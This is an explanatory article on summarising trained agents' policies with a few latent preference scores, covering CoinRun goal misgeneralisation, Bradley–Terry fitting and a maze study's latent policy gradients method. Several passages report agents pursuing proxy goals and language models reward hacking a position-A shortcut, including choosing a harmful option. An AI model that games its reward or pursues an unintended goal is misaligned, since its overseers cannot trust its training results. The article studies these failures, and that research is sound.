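# Low-Dimensional Latent Variables as Interpretable Summaries of Agent Policies During Training

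## Policies, training and what a latent variable is

Researchers can sometimes describe what a trained AI agent tends to pursue with a few numbers, such as how strongly it favours crosses over rings or red things over blue ones. These numbers are latent variables, which researchers can't observe directly but infer because they help to explain or predict what the agent does. The agent itself may consist of millions or billions of numbers, hardly any of which means much alone. A short description would be useful if it still predicted the agent's behaviour in untested situations, and more useful if researchers could predict the description itself from the training plan. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, attempted both with small agents that navigate mazes.

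### Policies and how training changes them

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the idea with a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward, a number that scores how things are going, is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy the thermostat might learn is "on below 70, off otherwise", which can be written in one line. Most policies of interest can't be, because the rule is a neural network whose behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a language model, the situation is usually a prompt and the action is a whole reply.

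Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $J(\theta)$ for the total reward the policy earns on average. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise $J$ fastest, and take a step that way:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

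Here $A_t$, the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Training repeats this over many episodes. The update strengthens whatever actions came before a high reward, because the formula has no term for what the agent was heading towards when it received the reward.

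Large systems are trained in a sequence of stages called the training pipeline. Each stage has its own objective, and not every stage uses reward. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one pipeline in unusual detail. The largest of the team's six language models has about 379 billion parameters. It first learned to predict the next fragment of text, over some 15 trillion fragments, and then continued on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. The team next used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, for domains such as search and tool use, merged their weights into a single model, and finished by training that model to imitate demonstrations. Each stage starts from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that the previous stage produced. The team released 380 checkpoints in all, so outsiders can examine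 the same model at dozens of points in its training. Brown and Young's pipelines are much smaller, with one or two stages each.

### Why the reward does not reveal the goal

Training covers only some of the situations an agent will meet. Situations unlike those it trained on are called out-of-distribution. In these situations, an agent may perform badly because its skills no longer work. It may also keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of it, the best known of which uses a video game called CoinRun.

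In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. After the agent had become good at this, they moved the coin to random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

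A policy of fetching coins and a policy of going right would have earned the same reward throughout training, so it was impossible to tell from the reward which one the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers chose, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent behaves as if it were maximising. Both "go right" and "go to the end wall" fit the agent's observed behaviour, so they built levels with an end wall the agent could pass through. The agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

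Success rates can also mislead. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) promotes a company's proprietary remedy, but it also reports a useful comparison. The standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, which could suggest a moderate interest in coins, but a policy that only moves or jumps right got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues thought the remaining gap plausibly came from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

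More varied training fixes this particular failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped a great deal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the original failure, then trained an agent with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level, and it then collected coins placed anywhere. But somebody has to know which feature to vary, and although this is easy to see in hindsight with a coin and a wall, it is much harder with a language model trained on trillions of fragments of text.

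*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training for high reward can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. It defines a proxy goal as one that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some new ones. Suppose total rewards run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in 1% of training levels. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average, so any training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may stop at that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't account for the learner's inductive biases. The paper also studies training in which an adversary keeps selecting the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable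 score. In theory this prevents the failure. In the experiments it made the failure rarer but didn't always eliminate it, and it requires a reliable reward in the unusual levels where the two goals differ.

Language models show the same pattern. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but when the researchers shuffled the options, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and its accuracy was 0.31, compared with 0.82 without the biased training. Some models often reached the right number in their written reasoning and then picked A anyway. Some of the larger models resisted the shortcut and kept both high accuracy and a normal spread of answers, so a confounded reward does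 not by itself determine whether a model learns the shortcut. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for the underlying condition, in which behaviour during training cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

### Latent variables as summaries

Suppose someone never mentions how much she likes spicy food, but over twenty meals she orders the vindaloo, adds chilli oil to her noodles and avoids the korma. One number, her liking for heat, explains most of these choices and also predicts what she will choose from a menu she has never seen. Her liking for heat is a latent variable, which means we can't measure it directly and have to infer it from her orders. It is useful if it predicts her choices correctly. Psychologists do the same thing more formally when they infer extraversion from questionnaire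 answers.

In the multiple-choice study, Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model most susceptible to the shortcut, a choice between a harmful option and honest work. After the biased training, it picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A, and in 0% when the researchers swapped the two options. A single latent variable, the model's tendency to pick position A, accounts for both results, whereas a preference for harm accounts only for the first. The test used one prompt, sampled 50 times in each arrangement, so it provides little evidence about the model's values in general. It does show why a summary has to be tested in situations other than the ones that suggested it.

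A good summary of a policy uses few numbers, each with a meaning a person can state. It must also correctly predict how the agent will behave in new situations, which is the hardest requirement to meet. In CoinRun, for example, the final training reward is a single number with a clear meaning, but it does not correctly predict the agent's behavior in new situations.

The full set of parameters has the opposite problem. Brown and Young point out that one could trivially take every parameter of the network as a latent variable. Anyone with this summary could run the network and reproduce its behaviour exactly, but the summary would be useless because it is no shorter than the agent and no single parameter has a readable meaning. To find out what the agent does in an unusual situation, one would still have to think of the situation and try it. The CoinRun agent's parameters already determined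 how it would respond to a misplaced coin, but someone had to move the coin to find out. Brown and Young use 10 latent variables for networks with 4.8 million parameters.

### From training to latents, and from latents to behaviour

Two maps organise the subject. One runs from the training pipeline to the latent variables: given these stages in this order, what values will the latents have at the end? The other runs from the latent variables to behaviour: given these values, what will the agent do in this situation? With $\Omega$ for the pipeline and $w$ for the latents, the whole scheme is

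$$\Omega \;\longmapsto\; w_\Omega \;\longmapsto\; \text{predicted behaviour}$$

CoinRun roughly illustrates how the maps fit together. Suppose two numbers describe the agent, $c$ for the pull of the coin and $r$ for the pull of the right-hand end. (These numbers are only an illustration; Langosco and colleagues did not fit them.) When the coin is at the right-hand end, both pulls point the same way and the agent's behaviour depends only on $c + r$, so an agent with $c = 5$ and $r = 0$ acts exactly like one with $c = 0$ and $r = 5$. When the coin is to the agent's left, the behaviour depends on $r - c$, so the two agents go in opposite directions. This map from latents to behaviour shows that placing the coin to the agent's left would tell the two agents apart.

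The map from training to latents has to specify how the total is divided between $c$ and $r$. When the coin is always at the end, nearly all of it seems to go to $r$. When the coin is placed at random in a small share of levels, $c$ gets more. The training levels alone cannot explain the first result, since they reward both pulls equally. The learner also matters, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that the goals an agent ends up with tend to be those that are easier to learn. They saw a similar preference in a maze task. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of the 102 cases they counted, although its training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape. A usable map therefore has to include facts about the network and the learning algorithm as well as the list of objectives. Brown and Young's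 method, latent policy gradients, estimates some of these facts from data and then simulates training on the latents instead of the network.

With only the map from latents to behaviour, we can summarise an existing agent by measuring its latents and predicting its behaviour from them. Having both maps also lets us predict the behaviour of an agent that nobody has trained yet. The two maps can fail separately. If a prediction is wrong, either the latents had the wrong values or no values of those latents could have described the agent, and these problems need different fixes.

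Researchers can obtain latent variables in three ways. They can fit them to an agent's choices by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. They can train a second network on many agents' trajectories or weights to compress each policy into a short vector. Or they can read them from the activations in the agent's own network, as with the persona vectors that Lambert covers in his chapter on the character of language models.

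Different sources can disagree about the same agent. The CoinRun agent had a critic, a component that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions right beside the end wall, and that the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on those values. A summary based on the critic would have predicted that the agent stops at the wall, but the agent went through it every time. Fitting latents to the agent's choices avoids this problem because those choices are what the summary has to predict. It also requires no access to the network's internals.

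## Turning an agent's choices into preference scores

An agent's preference score for an object is higher the more often the agent chooses it. Brown and Young fitted these scores to 298 maze agents and used them to study how an agent's training history affects what it pursues. The scores are the latent variables, and a simple choice rule maps them to behaviour.

### The maze experiments

Each maze is an 8×8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The software discards layouts with sealed-off squares, then puts the agent and a goal object in random empty squares. The agent receives the maze as a 128×128-pixel colour image and moves one square at a time.

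Every object has a colour and a shape. The 12 possible training goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The tests added green and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond, for 24 objects in all.

The agents are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common design for processing images. Brown and Young trained them with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method, for 3 million steps per stage. A one-stage agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross. A two-stage agent then trained for a second stage with its own goal. For 108 of the agents, the goal was the only object in the training mazes. The others trained some of the time with a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

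After training, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded how often it reached one, the other or neither. The 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, or 27,600 in total. Agents trained without distractors had never encountered two objects at once, so every test was out-of-distribution for them.

### The choice rule

Suppose each object has a positive weight, and the agent picks an object with a probability equal to that object's share of the total weight. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace this rule to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, and point out that it takes its usual form if each weight is the exponential of a score. With two objects, A and B, whose scores are $V_A$ and $V_B$, this gives

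$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}} = \sigma(V_A - V_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Rearranging gives the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = V_A - V_B$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. The agent has a 50% chance of picking A when the scores are equal, a 73% chance when A's score is 1 higher, and a 95% chance when it is 3 higher.

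This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Brown and Young report their scores in Elo points. One unit of $V$ in the formula above is about 174 Elo points.

AI researchers call an agent that follows this rule Boltzmann-rational. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to model people whose choices a robot is trying to learn from. Their version multiplies each score by a coefficient $\beta$, which represents how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choices are completely random when $\beta$ is zero and become optimal as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Jeon and colleagues justify the rule as the distribution that assumes the least (technically,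 the one with the highest entropy) if all we know about a chooser is that its choices come within some margin of the best available reward on average. A wider margin corresponds to a lower $\beta$.

Choice data alone can't separate $\beta$ from the scores, because only their product appears in the formula. An agent that mildly prefers crosses but reliably acts on that preference can get the same fitted scores as one that strongly prefers crosses but often fails to choose them. Brown and Young's scores therefore combine how much an agent favours an object with how consistently the agent reaches it.

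### Fitting scores to three objects

A hypothetical agent chooses between a cross, a ring and a diamond, two at a time, 100 times per pair. It picks the cross over the ring 80 times, the ring over the diamond 75 times and the cross over the diamond 90 times.

The first two results give odds of 4 to 1 for cross over ring and 3 to 1 for ring over diamond. Adding score differences multiplies odds, so the odds for cross over diamond should be 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%. The observed rate is 90%, so no set of scores matches all three results exactly. We therefore use the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With the diamond's score set to 0, these are about 1.03 for the ring and 2.34 for the cross.

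There is also a way to reach such scores one game at a time, which is how chess federations use Elo. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, write the update as

$$V_A \leftarrow V_A + \eta\,(o - p), \qquad V_B \leftarrow V_B - \eta\,(o - p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that A wins, $o$ is 1 if A does win and 0 if it loses, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A win that the scores already predicted barely moves them, while an upset moves them a lot. Tang and colleagues show that this is a form of gradient descent on the prediction error.

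A second agent picks the cross over the ring 80 times, the ring over the diamond 80 times, and the diamond over the cross 80 times. Its preferences are circular, so no set of scores can match them all. Any scores that put the cross above the ring and the ring above the diamond must also put the cross above the diamond, but this agent prefers the diamond to the cross. The best fit gives all three objects the same score.

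| Pair | First agent, observed | First agent, fitted | Second agent, observed | Second agent, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross over ring | 80% | 79% | 80% | 50% |
| Ring over diamond | 75% | 74% | 80% | 50% |
| Cross over diamond | 90% | 91% | 20% | 50% |

Anyone with the full table of results can predict the second agent as well as the first. The second agent is incoherent only in that one number per object can't describe its choices. Incoherence can also be milder. An agent might rank the three objects consistently but pick the cross over the diamond only 60% of the time, when its other choices imply over 90%. Scores would then give the correct ranking but misstate how often the agent picks one object over another.

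### When the agent reaches neither object

Some episodes end before the agent reaches any object, so Brown and Young treat "no goal" as another option with its own score. For each pair of objects, they leave out each of the three outcomes in turn and rescale the rates of the other two to add up to 100%.

One set of 100 episodes yields three pairwise comparisons. Suppose an agent reaches the red cross in 60 episodes, the blue ring in 20, and neither ("no goal") in 20. Each comparison uses only the episodes that ended in one of the two outcomes being compared. The cross beats the ring 75% of the time and also beats "no goal" 75% of the time, while the ring and "no goal" tie.

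This also sets a zero point for the scores. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score changes none of them. Scores fitted only to choices between objects would therefore have no natural zero, and researchers couldn't compare them across agents. Brown and Young shift each agent's scores so that "no goal" is at zero. A positive score then means that, ignoring the third outcome, the agent is more likely to reach the object than to end the episode with nothing. Most scores were negative on average because the agents typically didn't pursue most objects.

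The rescaling step assumes that removing one option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. People violate this assumption when some options are near-copies of each other. Bobu and colleagues asked people to choose a route across a grid. With one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5% went left. Another group had two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. Under the Boltzmann rule, the share going left should have fallen to 23%, but it was 41%.

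Two red objects in a maze could cause similar trouble. An agent might head for anything red but get stuck in half of all mazes. With one red object, it would succeed half the time, so red objects would score zero. The choice rule would then predict that with two red objects the agent reaches one of them in two-thirds of episodes, but a second red object makes little difference if the agent is stuck. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that the Boltzmann rule isn't the only plausible model of noisy choice. In random-utility models, for instance, the chooser always takes the best option, but the value of each option varies between occasions.

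### Are the agents coherent enough for scores?

If the choice rule holds, 24 scores can replace the results on all 276 pairs. PPO does not guarantee that the rule will hold. An agent could have learned to respond to colour in some pairs and to shape in others, and so produce circles like the one above.

Brown and Young tested the scores by cross-validation. For each agent, they divided the 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three groups and predicted the results in the fourth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the agent's rates for the two objects were within 10 percentage points of each other. The predicted chance of choosing an object was off by about nine percentage points on average.

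This is good evidence that the agents have something close to a single ranking of objects. The test held out entire pairs, so a table of past results would have had no entries for them. The scores could predict choices on these pairs only because agents that often choose an object over some alternatives tend to choose it over others too.

The choice rule may not be exactly right. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and human votes on language models, and rejected it with high confidence on all eight. Systems that give each player a single score still predicted results better than more flexible systems on several of the datasets. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to most players playing few games, which gives a flexible model too little data to learn from. The more flexible systems predicted better on Hearthstone, an online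 card game, where the dataset has only 27 competitors with over 4,600 games each. The maze data are closer to Hearthstone than to chess, since each object appears in 2,300 episodes per agent. A richer choice rule might therefore describe these agents better, although it would need more numbers per object.

A score also averages over many different mazes, so it can hide how an agent's choices depend on the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a maze-solving network and found that it pursued multiple goals depending on the context. An agent that reaches the cross in 60% of episodes may slightly prefer crosses in every maze, or it may go for whichever object is nearer and favour the cross only when the distances are similar. The score would be the same in either case, and telling the two apart would require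 sorting the episodes by distance.

### How training history affects the scores

To find out what the agents had learned about colours and shapes, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature. The score for red, for example, is the average score of the six red objects. The findings below come from agents trained without distractors.

The first concerns salience, meaning how readily the agents come to value a feature. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Both goals were red, so the difference can't come from the colour alone. Agents seem to value red more than the shape when the shape is hard to pick up, and less when it is easy. Averaged over all the one-stage agents trained on each feature, shape usually outweighed colour.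 The cross had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. Black is also the colour of the walls, which may be why agents trained on black goals relied on shape.

Training on one feature also raised or lowered the scores of features that had never appeared in the goal. Brown and Young call this feature confusion, and their saliency matrix is meant to capture it, among other things.

Values learned early in training also persist. One agent learned to reach blue diamonds and then spent its second stage on red crosses. It ended up valuing crosses, but still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. The two-stage agent had twice as much training, which weakens that comparison. Brown and Young's main control avoids this problem. To measure the lasting effect of blue, they compared pipelines that had blue only in the first goal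 with pipelines that were identical except for a different colour in its place. Across the two-stage pipelines, a feature that appeared only in the first goal had a much higher final score than in the matched pipelines without it, whether or not the two goals shared another feature.

The persistence of these values isn't very surprising. The second stage contains no blue diamonds, so the agent never loses reward by going to one, and training doesn't directly discourage the habit. A second stage with blue diamonds as distractors would be a harder test of persistence.

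When the two goals share a feature, training on the second goal strengthens the agent's preference for that feature and limits how much it learns to value the new one. An agent that had learned to reach a red object of another shape and then trained on red crosses came to value red even more, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage pipelines without distractors, again by swapping features. The shared feature scored much higher than when it appeared only in the second goal, and the new feature scored much lower than when the two goals shared no features.

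The policy-gradient update suggests why. An agent that already heads for red things will reach the red cross from the first episode of the second stage. Its actions then do about as well as the policy's average, so the advantages are small and the updates teach it little about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation. Performance often drops when the goal changes and then recovers quickly. In some pipelines it doesn't drop, and Brown and Young point out that in these cases the new goal has a feature the agent had already learned to pursue.

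The order of the stages should therefore matter when the goals share a feature. Brown and Young paired each pipeline with its reverse, so that both agents had trained on the same two goals for the same number of steps. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross much less if it came in the second goal than if it came in the first. Order made no strong difference when the goals shared no feature. Brown and Young estimate that order explains a relatively small part of the overall variation in preferences.

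Agents trained on more distinct features also pursued more objects in general, so a second training stage with a new goal may leave an agent with both the old values and the new ones. If the new goal resembles the old one, the agent may hardly learn the new feature. Its training reward will look fine in either case.

### How far the findings reach

The preference for shape over colour is the finding most likely to depend on the details of the experiment. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite preference in their yellow-line maze. Brown and Young attribute their result to the built-in tendencies of CNNs, citing earlier work in which CNNs classified objects by shape. But the research on image classifiers is mixed. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two kinds of CNN on images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Both favoured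 colour, which was easier to read from the network before training. In one of the networks, shape was even harder to recover from some layers after training than before.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested trained classifiers on images with one kind of information removed at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they scrambled local shape by shuffling small patches. The same network design with a modern training recipe kept 62% in the scrambling test. They also found that models for medical images rely more on colour. So "CNNs prefer shape" is too broad. Hermann and Lampinen's findings suggest a more specific guess for the mazes, which is that the cross wins because an untrained network already responds to it strongly at this size and resolution. Someone could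 check this without training any agents.

The colour preference in the yellow-line maze can depend on which colours the agent has to choose between. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many of the agents chose it over the gem, which looks like a preference for shape.

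Their explanation is that a computer stores yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel of the image and get the same reward. Agents that happened to use the green channel went for the green line because it was green. In mazes with a black background, 100 new agents split about evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. Brown and Young avoided this problem by drawing red, blue and green in one channel each.

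A more serious concern is that Brown and Young used only one seed per training pipeline. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, agents with identical training plans ended up with opposite preferences, and some were very unusual. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Brown and Young reply that their many pipelines are permutations of one another, which serves a similar purpose to repeating each one. This is reasonable for the averages, because a lucky seed in one pipeline should have little effect on an average over dozens of them. But individual agents, such as the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent, might have come out differently on a second run. It is also unclear how much of an agent's score profile is due to chance rather than its pipeline, and the share due to chance limits how well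 any method could predict the profile from the pipeline alone.

Accidental contact also affects the scores. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time because it was in the way. They therefore count 80% as a full preference. Under the choice rule, 80% is a score lead of only 1.4, or about 240 Elo points, even if the agent has no interest in the other object. The rate in the 8×8 mazes may be different, but some of the contact that Brown and Young counted as choice was probably accidental. Adding an invisible object to their tests would show how much.

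These results all come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young list other algorithms as a priority for future work, particularly those that learn the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. The explanation of blocking above relies on the policy-gradient update, so those algorithms would be a good test of it.

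## Predicting how the latent variables change during training

Latent policy gradients is Brown and Young's method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training plan. It simulates training as gradient ascent on the ten latent variables, then applies the choice rule to the resulting values.

### From ten latents to an object's value

The method describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes in the tests. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 for everything else. If $w$ is the list of ten latents, the object's value is

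$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $S$, the saliency matrix, is a 10×10 table of numbers. Multiplying $S$ by $w$ gives one value for each feature, and the dot product with $\phi$ adds up the values of the features the object has. The value of a red cross is therefore the value of red plus the value of cross.

These object values are preference scores on the scale used by the choice rule, with "no goal" fixed at zero. A simulated agent alone with one object of value $v$ reaches it with probability $\sigma(v)$. With two objects, the probabilities of reaching A, reaching B and reaching neither are proportional to $e^{v_A}$, $e^{v_B}$ and 1.

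Adding up feature values restricts which agents $w$ can describe. For example, no choice of $w$ could describe an agent that seeks red crosses but ignores all other red things and all other crosses.

Without $S$, the method would be simpler, with one latent for the value of each feature, but it could not account for the salience differences and feature confusion in the maze agents. Simulated training would raise the values of the goal's colour and shape equally and leave the values of all other features unchanged.

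### Simulating a stage of training

Latent policy gradients changes $w$ so as to raise a stand-in for the average reward. Suppose the stage has one goal and no distractor, and let $p = \sigma(v)$ be the simulated agent's chance of reaching the goal. The objective is

$$J(w) = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term is the expected reward if reaching the goal earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The second is $\tau$ times the entropy of the outcome, which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when $p$ is one half.

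With the first term alone, $J$ would keep rising with $v$, and the final value of the goal would depend on how long the simulation ran. The entropy term gives $J$ a peak at a finite value of $v$. Its coefficient $\tau$ is separate from the coefficient of PPO's own entropy bonus, which is 0.01 in these experiments. Brown and Young estimate $\tau$ from the agents' choices, so in effect it covers whatever keeps a trained agent from reaching its goal every time.

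The simulation starts with all ten latents at the same value, $w_0$, and takes 100 steps of gradient ascent on the first goal's objective. If there is a second stage, it uses the second goal's objective and starts from the ten latent values reached in the first stage, which are the only information carried over.

### Fitting the shared parameters

An outer loop chooses $S$, $\tau$ and $w_0$. For each agent and each pair of test objects, it simulates the agent's pipeline, predicts how often the agent will reach one object, the other or neither, and compares the prediction with the observed rates. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of rates, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ. Every step of the simulation is differentiable, so the loop can adjust all the shared parameters by gradient descent to reduce the error. The 298 agents and 276 pairs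 provide about 82,000 comparisons. Brown and Young made one pass through them, in batches of 64, because further passes gave similar results.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Same for all agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and distractors | The training plan | No |
| Latents $w$ | Simulation | No, one set per pipeline |
| Saliency matrix $S$ (55 numbers) | Fitting | Yes |
| Entropy weight $\tau$ (0.698) | Fitting | Yes |
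| Starting value $w_0$ (−0.372) | Fitting | Yes |
| Choice rates | Test mazes | No |

The method never fits a latent to an individual agent, so two agents with the same pipeline get the same $w$ even if their random seeds gave them different preferences.

$S$ has 100 entries, but Brown and Young can set the 45 below the diagonal to zero because many matrices give the same predictions. If one rotates the ten latents and adjusts $S$ to match, every object's value will respond to training exactly as before. The starting point is an exception, since a rotation would generally give the latents unequal starting numbers. Single latents therefore mean very little. Ring comes last in the list of features, so its value depends on one latent, while black comes first and its value depends on all ten. A different order would change this. A person can read the ten feature values, $Sw$, but not the latents.

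### Where a stage ends

The chain rule splits the gradient of $J$ into three factors. The log-odds of $p$ are just $v$, so the first is

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = 1 + \tau \log\frac{1-p}{p} = 1 - \tau v$$

The slope of the logistic function gives the second, $dp/dv = p(1-p)$. The third is the direction in $w$ that raises $v$ fastest, $S^T\phi$, where $S^T$ is $S$ with its rows and columns swapped. Together,

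$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\; p(1-p)\; S^T\phi$$

The middle factor is always positive, so the gradient is zero only when $v = 1/\tau$, and training moves $v$ toward that value from either side. With $\tau = 0.698$, $v$ settles at about 1.43, or roughly 250 Elo points. A simulated agent with that value reaches its goal in 81% of episodes.

Every training goal, whether a red cross or a black diamond, ends its own stage at 1.43. A cross's greater salience shows in how the 1.43 is divided between the goal's colour and its shape, not in how strongly the agent ends up preferring the goal. This division affects the agent's choices between other objects.

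### Training as projection

During a stage without a distractor, $w$ moves only along the line $S^T\phi$, and it stops when the goal's value is $1/\tau$. That is enough to work out the end point without simulating the steps. If $v_{\text{old}}$ is the value of the goal when the stage begins,

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^T\phi\rVert^2}\; S^T\phi$$

The settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$ form a hyperplane, a flat surface in the ten-dimensional space of latents. With two latents, it would be a straight line. Training moves $w$ along the direction $S^T\phi$, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so $w$ ends at its projection, the nearest point on the hyperplane. Each stage therefore makes the smallest change to the latents that gives its goal this value. A pipeline with several stages is a series of these projections, each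 starting where the previous one ended.

The same formula appears in work on continual learning, which studies models that learn one task after another. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed a linear model with more parameters than data points, trained to convergence on each task in turn. They showed that training on each task projects the model's parameters onto the set of solutions to that task. When a task has a single data point, their update is the same as Brown and Young's, with $S^T\phi$ as the input and $1/\tau$ as the target. Stefan Kaczmarz published this procedure in 1937 as a way of solving systems of linear equations.

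Evron and colleagues used the projections to study forgetting, meaning the error on earlier tasks after training on later ones. For two tasks seen once each, forgetting is zero if their directions are parallel or perpendicular, and worst at angles in between. This result needs some care when applied to the mazes, because their measure counts a value as an error whether it is too high or too low. If two goals are moderately similar, training on the second usually pushes the value of the first above 1.43. Their measure counts this increase as forgetting, even though the agent's preference for the first goal is now stronger.

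They also proved that forgetting can be almost total in a long sequence of tasks, each seen once, if an adversary chooses the tasks. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) proved in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that randomly ordering the tasks prevents this if the sequence is long enough. We can infer little from either result about a two-stage pipeline whose order somebody chose.

Both papers assume that one setting of the parameters solves every task. The maze model meets this assumption when there are no distractors, because any $w$ that gives all colours one value and all shapes another, with the two values adding up to 1.43, satisfies every goal. The assumption could fail if an object is the goal in one stage and a distractor in another.

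### Similarity between objects

Training on a goal $g$ also changes the value of other objects. Write $k(a,b) = \phi_a \cdot SS^T\phi_b$ for any two objects $a$ and $b$. Multiplying the projection formula by $\phi_a \cdot S$ gives the new value of $a$:

$$v_a^{\text{new}} = v_a^{\text{old}} + \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g^{\text{old}}\right)\frac{k(a,g)}{k(g,g)}$$

The term in brackets is the goal's shortfall, or how far its value is below 1.43 when the stage begins. The fraction is the share of the goal's gain that passes to the other object. It is 1 for the goal itself. When it is negative, training on one object makes the agent avoid another.

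Brown and Young interpret $SS^T$ as a measure of how similar objects are from the network's point of view. These are the entries for five of the features:

| | Black | Blue | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.585 | 0.685 | 0.485 | −0.300 | 0.828 |
| Blue | 0.685 | 4.838 | −0.477 | −0.125 | 0.250 |
| Red | 0.485 | −0.477 | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 |
| Cross | −0.300 | −0.125 | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 |
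| Diamond | 0.828 | 0.250 | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 |

The diagonal entries work like learning rates. Cross has the highest of the ten features, at 8.882, and black has nearly the lowest. The other entries represent feature confusion. For instance, diamonds gain a little from training on black and lose from training on crosses.

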